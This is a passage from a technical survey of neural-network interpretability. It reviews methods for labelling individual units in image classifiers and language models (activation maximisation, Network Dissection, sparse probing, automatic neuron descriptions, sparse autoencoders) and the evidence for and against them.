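A single picture can also show only part of what a unit responds to. Nguyen and colleagues mention a CaffeNet unit that responds to both human and lion faces. Searches that start from different random images tend to end in similar pictures, so they may show only one of the two. The nine photographs that activate a unit most strongly can have the same problem. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) addresses this in CaffeNet by grouping the training images that activate a unit and starting a separate search from the average of each group.

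The basic method has changed little since 2009. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) uses the same update rule.

### Network Dissection

Both methods require a person to decide what the images have in common, which is slow for large networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated this step in *Network Dissection*. They combined several image collections into one called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the images are labelled pixel by pixel, so the labels show exactly which pixels belong to a lamp, for example. Labels for scenes and textures cover the whole image.

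The method labels a unit as follows.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the image and mark the pixels where the activation reaches the threshold.
4. For each concept, compare the marked pixels with the pixels that carry the concept's label.
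5. Give the unit the label of the concept with the best match, provided the match is good enough.

The measure of the match is called intersection over union, or IoU. If *M* is the set of marked pixels in an image and *L* is the set of pixels labelled with the concept, the score is:

IoU = (total pixels in both *M* and *L*) / (total pixels in *M*, *L* or both)

Both totals cover all images that have labels of the relevant type. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its IoU was above 0.04. They summarised each layer by its number of "unique detectors", the number of different concepts that at least one unit in the layer detects.

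For example, in a collection of 1,000 images with 100 pixels each, the threshold marks 500 of the 100,000 pixels for each unit. If lamps cover 900 pixels and 150 of a unit's marked pixels fall on lamps, the IoU is 150 / (500 + 900 − 150) = 0.12, three times the cut-off.

The cut-off is low. In this example, 54 marked pixels on lamps would be enough, although 89% of the marked area would lie elsewhere and 94% of the lamp area would be unmarked. That overlap is still far above chance, since only four or five of 500 randomly placed pixels would fall on lamps. The score is also biased against large concepts. If sky covered 20,000 pixels, a unit whose 500 marked pixels were all sky would still fail, because its score would be 500 / 20,000, or 0.025. According to Bau and colleagues, changing the cut-off altered the number of detectors but not which networks had more of them.

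Bau and colleagues checked the labels on an AlexNet trained on Places. People had already written descriptions of its units, and Bau and colleagues kept the units whose descriptions other raters accepted as valid. They then showed raters 15 image patches for each of these units and asked whether a phrase, from either a person or Network Dissection, described most of the patches. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also counted the kinds of concept in each layer in an extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*.

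| Convolutional layer | Units with a valid human description | Most common kinds | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | Colours (36), textures (19) | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | Textures (53), colours (45) | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | Objects (109), textures (64) | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | Objects (127), textures (72) | 82% | 59% |
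| 5 | 194 of 256 | Objects (114), textures (23) | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels did worst in the first layer, where Broden's 11 colours and 47 textures could describe only a minority of the units well. They did best in the fifth, where they described 71% of 194 units well, or about 138, which is slightly more than half of the whole layer. Some of the disagreements were about how to describe the same images. People called one fourth-layer unit a detector of windows, while the automatic label was "chequered". Both labels fit the images that activated the unit most strongly, but only a detector of chequered patterns would be expected to respond to a chessboard.

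Network Dissection made it practical to compare many networks, and the comparisons support the idea that what units detect depends on the training task. Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour. Three AlexNets trained from different random initial weights had similar numbers of detectors.

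Zhou, Bau and colleagues also took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued its training on Places. About 54% of the units in its fifth layer kept their labels. Others changed, including one that went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Many of the units that changed still preferred similar shapes, textures or colours.

In *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk tested units for colour in a more controlled way. They gave networks the same photographs in colour and in greyscale and compared each unit's average activation. They called a unit colour-sensitive if the difference was more than twice the standard deviation for its layer. In VGG-19, a later classifier with 19 layers, about 7% of the units in every layer met this threshold. The cut-off adjusts to each layer, which makes the steady percentage less informative. If the differences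 followed a normal distribution around zero, about 5% of units would count as colour-sensitive however small the differences were.

Their other result doesn't have this problem. The average effect of removing colour became smaller in deeper layers, while the units' preference for particular classes became stronger. They reached similar conclusions for AlexNet. They found a second-layer unit for purple and a fourth-layer unit for red that responded across many classes, and fifth-layer units that preferred both a colour and a class. They did not compare AlexNet's two branches, so we can't tell from their results whether the colour division in its early layers continues in deeper ones.

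### The rotation test

Network Dissection can label a unit with any of 1,197 concepts, so it might find a match for almost any pattern of activation. The number of labelled units therefore means little without a control, which Bau and colleagues created by rotating a layer.

The experiment used the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. At each position in an image, the layer's 256 units produce 256 activations, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in 256-dimensional space. A random rotation *Q* of this space turns the list of original activations, *f*, into a new list, *r* = *Qf*, in which each number is a weighted sum of all the original activations. The inverse rotation recovers the original list exactly, as *f* = *Q*<sup>T</sup>*r*. A network could apply this inverse at the start of the next layer and give the same answer for every image, so the rotated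 layer can discriminate between exactly the same things as the original.

When Bau and colleagues ran Network Dissection on the mixtures, they found 80% fewer unique detectors. Smaller rotations removed fewer detectors. Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on Places and one on ImageNet, and the number of detectors fell in both. When they retrained the later layers of an AlexNet from scratch, accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones, so the rotation hardly made the task harder to learn.

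The rotated layer matched far fewer concepts than the original, which shows that training had aligned many concepts with individual units. An earlier study had given reason to doubt this. It compared the images that most activated individual units with those that most activated random mixtures of units, and found no difference in how meaningful they were. If that were true here, the rotated layer should have matched about as many concepts as the original. The large drop also suggests that we lose information about this layer if we study arbitrary mixtures of its units. Concepts may align with individual units because ReLU acts on each unit separately.

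The test also shows that a network does not need units with clear labels to perform well, since the rotated layer is just as useful to the layers above it. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, also reduced the number of detectors considerably, while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that the technique lets a layer rotate more easily during training.

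The 20% of unique detectors that remained roughly indicate how many concepts the method would match in a layer whose units weren't specially aligned with concepts. The test can't detect features that superposition spreads over several units.

### How selective the labelled units are

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) questioned whether units with such labels should be called detectors. They ran ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the activations of about 5,200 units in the last convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers. They then scored each unit in several ways.

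One unit in the first fully connected layer seems to be an excellent detector of Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show Monarchs. That is a precision of 98%, well above the 75% that Zhou and colleagues required in 2014.

The unit also does well on class selectivity, which compares its average activation for one class, *μ*<sub>A</sub>, with its average for all other images, *μ*<sub>B</sub>:

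class selectivity = (*μ*<sub>A</sub> − *μ*<sub>B</sub>) / (*μ*<sub>A</sub> + *μ*<sub>B</sub>)

For Monarchs, the average is 39.2 and the score is 0.92, which implies an average of about 1.6 for everything else. But a unit can easily get a high score when most images do not activate it at all, as is the case here. In the second fully connected layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units scored above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. One unit there scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, so it was hardly specific to either. The score can also be too low. A unit whose activation is always 0.9 for one class and always 0.8 for everything else separates the class perfectly but scores only 0.06.

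Neither precision nor class selectivity measures how many Monarchs the unit misses. The data set contains 1,241 Monarch photographs, and a threshold that admits only the top 60 images includes 59 of them, or about 5%. The Monarch photographs are spread over the unit's entire activation range, and 72 of them do not activate it at all.

A lower threshold catches more Monarch butterflies but also more images of other things. To find the best compromise, Gale and colleagues used a measure called informedness, which is the share of Monarchs above the threshold minus the share of other images above it. A perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. The Monarch unit scored 0.82 at its best threshold, but Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above that threshold were not Monarchs.

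These two numbers seem to contradict each other, partly because the paper uses "false-alarm rate" in two senses. It defines the rate as the share of non-Monarch images that exceed the threshold, but if that share were 99%, informedness could not be higher than 0.01. The reported figure must instead be the share of images above the threshold that are not Monarchs, which is how the paper explains it in the results.

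This kind of share depends heavily on how rare the class is, and only about one image in 580 is a Monarch. If the threshold admits 92% of Monarchs and 10% of other images, its informedness is 0.82.

| | Monarchs above threshold | Other images above threshold | Share that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,241 Monarchs and 720,295 others | 1,142 | 72,030 | 98.4% |
| 1,241 Monarchs and 1,241 others | 1,142 | 124 | 9.8% |

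The unit behaves in the same way in both rows. (The published numbers do not fit together exactly. Since 72 Monarchs never activate the unit, an informedness of 0.82 allows at most about 98.7% false alarms.)

Rarity therefore explains much of the most striking number in the paper. It does not explain the misses at the strict threshold, because the 5% is a share of Monarchs and does not depend on the number of other images. Gale and colleagues also measured what share of a class's images activate a unit more than any image from another class. The best result among the units they analysed was 8%, for another Monarch unit. The test is very demanding, since one odd photograph among 720,000 can greatly lower a unit's score, but a true butterfly detector would surely do better.

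They conclude that the first Monarch unit responds to an unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. This description fits the evidence better than the label "Monarch detector". The unit is still highly selective at its highest activations, and the network may recognise butterflies by combining many such units.

One weakness of these scores is that they use ImageNet's own classes. A unit that responds to all dogs' faces would score badly for any single breed, whereas the workers in the 2014 study could have written "dog". Gale and colleagues partly avoided this problem by combining ImageNet's three classes of bus when they tested units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. Only 300 of the 100,000 test images showed buses. For one of the two best-scoring units in VGG-16, buses made up 45 of the 100 images that activated it most, which is far above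 chance but well short of 75%. The best-scoring unit in an InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet had no buses among its top 100 images, although its average activation was 72.5 for buses and 22.8 for other images. An IoU above 0.04 therefore does not guarantee that a unit responds most strongly to the concept in its label.

Gale and colleagues also tested synthesised images, using a generator to make them look realistic. They showed volunteers 100 such images for each unit and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least five people judged each unit.

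| AlexNet layer | Average share answering "yes" | Units for which at least 80% answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| First fully connected layer | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| Output layer | 71.2% | 59.3% |

When people recognised something in an output unit's images, it nearly always matched the unit's class. In the two hidden layers, fewer than 5% of units had images that people consistently recognised. Even for those units, the name people gave matched the class of the most activating photograph only 34% of the time in the convolutional layer and 23% in the fully connected layer.

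These percentages do not mean that over 95% of hidden units are meaningless. Volunteers had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a unit that responded clearly to stripes would have counted as a failure. The task was also harder than naming the theme of real photographs. Still, the results show that we can't assume people will recognise an object in a typical synthesised image.

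### Whether the pictures can be trusted

A recognisable picture may still be misleading. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which activation maximisation produces whatever picture they choose. In one example, they added a unit to InceptionV1 that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a doughnut when visualised.

The trick needs a small classifier that outputs *E* = 1 for a photograph and *E* = 0 for a synthesised image. This is an easy task because the two look very different at every stage of the search. Let *F* be the activation of the network's feather unit, *D* that of its doughnut unit and *k* a very large number. The new unit's activation is then in effect:

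*A* = ReLU(*D* − *kE*) + ReLU(*F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

For a photograph, the first term is zero and *A* equals *F*. For a synthesised image, the second term is zero and *A* equals *D*. When Geirhos and colleagues used this method to rearrange the pictures for the entire output layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

They also manipulated the synthesised images without a classifier, by adding units that are inactive for every photograph but determine the synthesised image once the activation is high enough. This works because synthesised images usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does. In a residual network, it made the images for all 512 units of one layer nearly identical without changing the accuracy.

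Few networks contain deliberate tricks of this kind, so it matters more whether ordinary networks also process synthesised images differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in an unmodified InceptionV1. They synthesised an image for each output unit and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes, such as cats and pizza. The synthesised images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

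This is good evidence that such images reach the output by a different route from photographs, but it covers only output units and one way of making the images. Geirhos and colleagues chose output units because their intended meaning is known. Images made for hidden units might do better or worse.

They also proved a limit on any method of this type. Suppose we know which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, 1 and 0, and want to predict its activation for a new photograph. Two units with the same extremes could give 0.9 and 0.1. Without further knowledge, the safest guess is 0.5, which we could have made without any pictures. The proof covers neural networks in general, and even functions that only rise as their input rises. Strong additional knowledge, for example that the activation changes very slowly from image to image, can make some prediction possible. The theorem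 concerns only what pictures can guarantee, so they may still be a useful guide to most real units. Experiments with people can measure how useful they are.

### Whether newer models have clearer units

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran a large experiment of this kind. They tested 767 units from nine networks. The smallest network was InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, and the largest had 89 million. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that did not. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more, so guessing would score 50%.

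With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time, and the differences between networks were small. Synthesised images were less useful than photographs for every network. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and two of the most recent designs were harder. One of these was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Training on more data did not make networks easier to interpret overall.

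The score of 80% came from the easiest possible version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder for two networks by choosing photographs at about the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores dropped sharply with real examples and fell almost to chance with synthesised ones. People who can identify the images that activate a unit most strongly may therefore have little idea how it responds to other images. Gale and colleagues found the same weakness in precision scores.

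Network Dissection used a different measure, and its results seem to conflict with these. In Network Dissection, deeper networks had more unique detectors, and residual networks had the most. Bau and colleagues counted the different concepts that a layer's units matched, and a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues divided this count by the number of units, VGG scored higher than the residual networks. Zimmermann and colleagues chose units at random, so a large layer had no such advantage.

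Single units might also be the wrong thing to test in newer models, if those models spread their features over many units. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) avoids this problem by testing features from sparse autoencoders. It compares two vision transformers trained on labelled images with four general-purpose models, including CLIP and DINOv3. Participants predicted where in a new image a feature would be active and, in a separate task, described what it represented. The analysis included 13,400 responses from 377 people.

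The features of the general-purpose models were consistently harder to interpret than those of models of the same size trained on labelled images. A model's performance on other tasks did not correlate with the clarity of its features. Sparse autoencoders are imperfect, so they may have missed clearer features in some of the models. But the result makes it less likely that newer vision models are hard to interpret only because researchers have looked at single units.

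## Labelling single neurons in language models

The methods for labelling image units carry over to text with little change. Researchers run a large collection of text through a model, record a neuron's activation at every token, and read the passages where it is highest. Attention lets the activation depend on earlier tokens as well as the current one.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known early example comes from a recurrent network, which reads text in order and carries forward a fixed-length list of numbers as a summary. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained one with 4,096 units to predict the next byte (roughly the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels for whether each review was favourable.

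They then trained a simple classifier to sort film reviews into positive and negative from the values of the 4,096 units. When they looked at how much each unit contributed, they found one whose values for positive and negative reviews formed two clearly separate groups. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. The unit therefore holds nearly all the information about sentiment that the classifier could find. The other 4,095 units might hold it too, which could be tested by training a classifier on them alone.

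Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews. The reviews came out positive or negative to match, although the negative ones sometimes contained favourable sentences. This is better evidence than a label, because it shows that the unit affects what the network writes. But reviews are an unusually easy case, because whether the reviewer liked the product affects the choice of words throughout, so keeping track of it is very useful for predicting the text.

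### Reading the text that activates a neuron

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. They randomly picked ten of the 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer. For each of these 160 neurons, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 shared.

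The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted some pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word. One first-layer neuron responded to text ending in "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, the patterns more often concerned meaning, and one neuron in the last layer responded to text about television shows. This shift resembles the one from textures to objects in image classifiers.

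A pattern had to appear in only three of 25 passages, whereas the 2014 study of scene classifiers by Zhou and colleagues required 75% of a unit's images to fit a single theme. A neuron could also pass with several unrelated patterns. Only one student examined each neuron, and the study did not compare the neurons with random mixtures of neurons. It shows that a neuron's strongest activations usually have something recognisable in common, but not that a typical neuron has one meaning.

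Geva and colleagues also looked at what the neurons do to the output. Leaving out constants, a feed-forward layer computes:

output = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*<sub>n</sub>*v*<sub>n</sub>

Here *a*<sub>i</sub> is the activation of neuron *i*, and *v*<sub>i</sub> is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the running vector when it is active. Multiplying *v*<sub>i</sub> by the model's final weights gives a score for each possible next token. Geva and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring token matched the next token in the passage that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate then rose to about 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

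For a few neurons, the top token matched the next word very well. One neuron in layer 15 had the top token "part", which was the next word in 92% of the 50 passages that activated it most, including one that ended "in large". But single neurons seldom determine a layer's output. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it.

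### Sparse probing

Reading the top passages starts from a neuron and looks for a feature. Sparse probing, which Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, introduced for this purpose, starts from a feature and looks for neurons. It works like this:

1. Collect text with the feature (for example, text in French) and text without it, and record the activations of all the neurons in one layer.
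2. For each neuron, take the difference between its average activation with and without the feature, and rank the neurons by the size of this difference.
3. Train a simple classifier that detects the feature from the best *k* neurons only.
4. Test the classifier on new text, and repeat for other values of *k* and other layers.

Gurnee and colleagues used the ranking mainly as a first filter. For small *k*, they then ran an algorithm that finds the best possible set of *k* neurons among those remaining. For larger *k*, they repeatedly retrained the classifier and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights.

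They scored each classifier by its F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of detections that are correct) with recall *R* (the share of real cases that it detects):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If *k* = 1 does as well as larger values, one neuron is enough to detect the feature. If the score rises with *k*, the information is spread over several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues tested more than 100 features in seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

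Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons in the early layers that detect each of 21 compound words, such as "social security". The test text contained the compound and similar phrases that shared only one of its words. Many single neurons separated the two almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from everything else almost perfectly.

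The invented activations below show how this can happen.

| Text | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| social media | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| national security | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| prime factors | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| magnetic field | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| second cousin | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If we test only the first three phrases, neuron A detects "social security" perfectly with a threshold of 2. If we test all six, A also passes that threshold on "prime factors". When the phrases are equally common, precision falls to 50% while recall stays at 100%, so F1 is 0.67. A higher threshold doesn't help, because A responds more strongly to "prime factors" than to "social security". With *k* = 3, a threshold of 7 on the sum gives an F1 of 1. All three neurons are polysemantic, but each responds to different unrelated phrases, so only "social security"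 activates them all.

The strongest activations would be a poor guide to neurons like these. One early neuron in the smallest model responded to a wide variety of phrases, but 16 of its 20 strongest activations in a collection of 10 billion tokens were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 passages would have given the neuron a simple and mostly wrong label.

In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that responded to the context of a passage, such as its language or source. One responded to French, and another to the word "return" in Go code but not in code in other programming languages. Setting a neuron that responded to French to zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and had almost no effect on other text. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Larger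 models can therefore have equally selective neurons but depend much less on each one.

These context neurons seem to be monosemantic, but Gurnee and colleagues stress how hard that is to prove. The French neuron also responds to French names in other languages, and a neuron could respond to a rare feature nobody has thought to test. Rarity can also inflate a probe's score, just as it made Gale and colleagues' butterfly unit look better than it was. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but in a wider collection of text, less than half of its activations were on titles, and most of the rest were on section headings.

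A score that rises with *k* does not prove superposition either. A model might detect athletes with one neuron for footballers, another for hockey players and so on. A single neuron would then do badly and several together would do well. Researchers can distinguish this from superposition by checking whether the neurons are active together. Separate neurons for each sport would respond to different people, whereas the "social security" neurons all respond to the same phrase.

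Gurnee and colleagues also compared single neurons with random mixtures of neurons as detectors of the compound words. The single neurons were better, which agrees with the rotation test on AlexNet. So even in layers where most neurons seem polysemantic, features are not spread over the neurons at random.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

If training reliably produces a certain neuron, models trained from different random starting weights should each have one like it. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* using GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They used five copies in each of two sizes, with the same design and training data but different starting weights.

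They ran 100 million tokens through the models and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one copy and every neuron in the other four. Since the best of many thousands of correlations can be fairly high by chance, they also correlated each neuron with random mixtures of the other model's neurons. They then computed:

excess correlation = average over the other four models of (best match with a neuron − best match with a random mixture)

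They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best matches have an average correlation of 0.80 among neurons and 0.25 among mixtures has an excess of 0.55, so it counts as universal. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons were universal, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in a Pythia model with 160 million weights, but 4.16% in the small GPT-2. The share may fall as models grow, but three models are too few to tell.

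Most universal neurons had a clear interpretation and belonged to one of a few families:

- Some respond to a single word or part of a word. They include "alphabet neurons", which respond to one letter and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a universal neuron of this kind.
- Some respond to the previous token, for example when it contains a comma.
- Some respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the token is.
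- Some respond to grammatical properties, such as negation, plurals or verb forms.
- Some respond to a topic or context, such as places in Canada or text that is not in English.

Other universal neurons are easier to describe by their effects. A prediction neuron raises the scores of a related set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and a suppression neuron lowers them. In all five copies of the medium model, prediction neurons became more common after the halfway point of the network, and suppression neurons became much more common in the last layers.

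A share of 1% to 5% is compatible with the claim that AlexNet's colour division appears in every run, because the GPT-2 test requires a single neuron to have a close counterpart in the other models, while the AlexNet claim is about groups. Two AlexNets could both put their colour filters on one card without any filter in one closely matching a filter in the other. The regular order of prediction and suppression neurons is a better comparison, because it also concerns where a kind of unit forms. It is less surprising than the colour division, though, because layers differ in their distance from the output, whereas AlexNet's two branches had the same design and received the same images.

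The GPT-2 result is better documented than the 2012 claim about AlexNet, but the percentage depends on an arbitrary threshold. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five copies of the small model through training. Three quarters of the way through, 5.7% of the neurons counted as universal at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. They compared one pair of models at a time, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 4.16%. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one stage were still universal at the next.

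Nandan and colleagues also set neurons to zero. Zeroing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others reportedly changed them very little. If this is right, about 94% of the model's feed-forward neurons would have little effect on its predictions. The result is surprising enough that it should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Labels written by another language model

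Reading passages by hand is too slow for models with hundreds of thousands of neurons, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the work with GPT-4 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 first receives passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation at each token, and writes a short label. In a separate step, it receives only the label and new text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

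OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2 model. Over 1,000 of these labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. In *Automated Interpretability* (2024), a set of class notes on this work, Atkinson and Feucht report that scores were generally lower in later layers and fell sharply in larger models.

A correlation can also make a label look better than it is. Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 4 and 4. A label that covers only the third token might give predictions of 0, 0, 10 and 0. This label misses one of the two tokens the neuron responds to, but its score is 0.58. If the same two activations occurred in a long text with zeros everywhere else, the score would approach 0.71.

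Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, applied two stricter tests to OpenAI's labels. The first checked whether a neuron responds to all text that mentions the concept in its label, and only to that text. The second checked whether changing the neuron's activation changes how the model handles that concept. Even the labels with the highest scores had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts.

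Later methods produce labels with higher scores. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, labelled all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights. They generated 25 candidate labels at a time and kept the one with the best score, for about five cents per neuron. The choice of label greatly affected the score. For one neuron in the last layer, a label about technical terms scored 0.04, while one about word fragments such as "ab" and "stab" scored 0.86.

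This model's neurons can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations, so Choi and colleagues labelled the two directions separately. One neuron's activation was strongly positive for text about the east of the United States and strongly negative for places on the west coast. A method that used only the highest activations would have missed the response to the west coast.

On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for labels by a human expert, who could revise them to improve their scores. Choi and colleagues calculated these scores with a model they had trained to predict activations from labels. The scores depend strongly on the scoring model. With a model that had no such training, the averages were 0.38 for the automatic labels and 0.34 for the expert's. The scores also came mostly from passages that strongly activate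 the neuron, so they do not measure how well a label fits weaker activations. Choi and colleagues mention neurons labelled as biblical that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

Later work has questioned whether one short label is enough. According to *NeuronScope* (2026), forcing a single description on each neuron produces vague generalisations that miss specific patterns of activation. Paulo et al. (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, applied automatic labelling to sparse-autoencoder features and found that describing the effects of changing a feature could explain some features that other methods missed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to describe their own workings explained themselves better than other models did, even more capable ones.

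### Neurons compared with sparse-autoencoder features

Labels may do badly because neurons are the wrong thing to label. Bills and colleagues tested this by searching for mixtures of neurons that were easier to explain. Starting from a random mixture in layer 10, they alternated between labelling it and adjusting it to fit the label better. Atkinson and Feucht report that these mixtures scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favours the mixtures, because only they were optimised for this score. Still, the layer contains mixtures that are much easier to label than its typical neuron.

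Sparse autoencoders look for such directions without labels, and for several years most researchers who traced how a model reaches an answer preferred the resulting features to neurons. However, *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) points out that each feature is typically a mixture of a very large number of neurons, which makes it hard to trace how one feature leads to another. A sparse autoencoder also reproduces the model's activations imperfectly, which leaves part of the computation unexplained.

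More recent work defends neurons as units for interpreting models. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that feed-forward neurons are almost as easy to interpret as sparse-autoencoder features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared how many neurons and how many sparse-autoencoder features a model needs for a task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B incomplete sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured how strongly it favoured "have" over "has". They estimated each neuron's contribution to this preference, then kept the neurons with the largest contributions and fixed all the others at their average activations.

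The main measure is called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (preference with the chosen neurons − preference with none) / (preference with all neurons − preference with none)

In this formula, "none" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. If the preference for the correct verb is 4.0 with all neurons, 0.5 with none and 3.8 with the chosen set, faithfulness is 3.3 / 3.5, or 0.94. Arora and colleagues also fixed only the chosen neurons at their averages, which should make the preference disappear.

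About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, out of more than 450,000 in the model. Circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller at the same level of faithfulness. The attention heads kept working normally in these tests, so the 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism for choosing a verb.

Arora and colleagues attribute the poor results for neurons in earlier comparisons to two choices. Researchers had used a noisy method to estimate each neuron's contribution, and they had treated the entries of the feed-forward layer's output vector as the "neurons" instead of the activations inside the layer. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries. This fits Elhage and colleagues' argument about rotation, because the layer adds its output directly to the running vector.

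They also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large contributions and used Choi and colleagues' automatic labels to pick out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the activations of any group except the one for the concept of a state changed the model's answer.

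Changing the activation of a single neuron was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of the 50 questions of this type. Like the sentiment neuron from 2017, this neuron can control a recognisable part of a model's output, but it is in a much larger transformer.

The researchers chose the 23 neurons, less than a tenth of the 257, for their clear labels. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The neurons in a small circuit also aren't necessarily monosemantic. A neuron can have one consistent role in a test that contains only sentences about verbs and still respond to unrelated things in other text, as the "social security" neurons do.

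Gurnee and colleagues (2024) took the small share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues' results weaken that argument, because a neuron can help explain one model even if no other model has a close match. Someone who wants a catalogue of parts that applies to many models has more reason to look beyond neurons. Researchers can also change the model so that its neurons are easier to label. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which most weights are zero. The neurons in their circuits often match natural concepts, but the models are less capable.

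## Removing units from image classifiers

A label describes when a unit responds. Researchers find out whether the network needs that unit by ablating it and testing the network again. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues used this method in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) to test whether the most selective units are also the most important.

### Selectivity and overall performance

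Morcos and colleagues studied a fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet. They scored each unit with the class-selectivity formula that Gale and colleagues later criticised, taking the class with the highest average activation as the unit's preferred class. They then held one unit at a time at zero and recorded how much the loss on test images rose.

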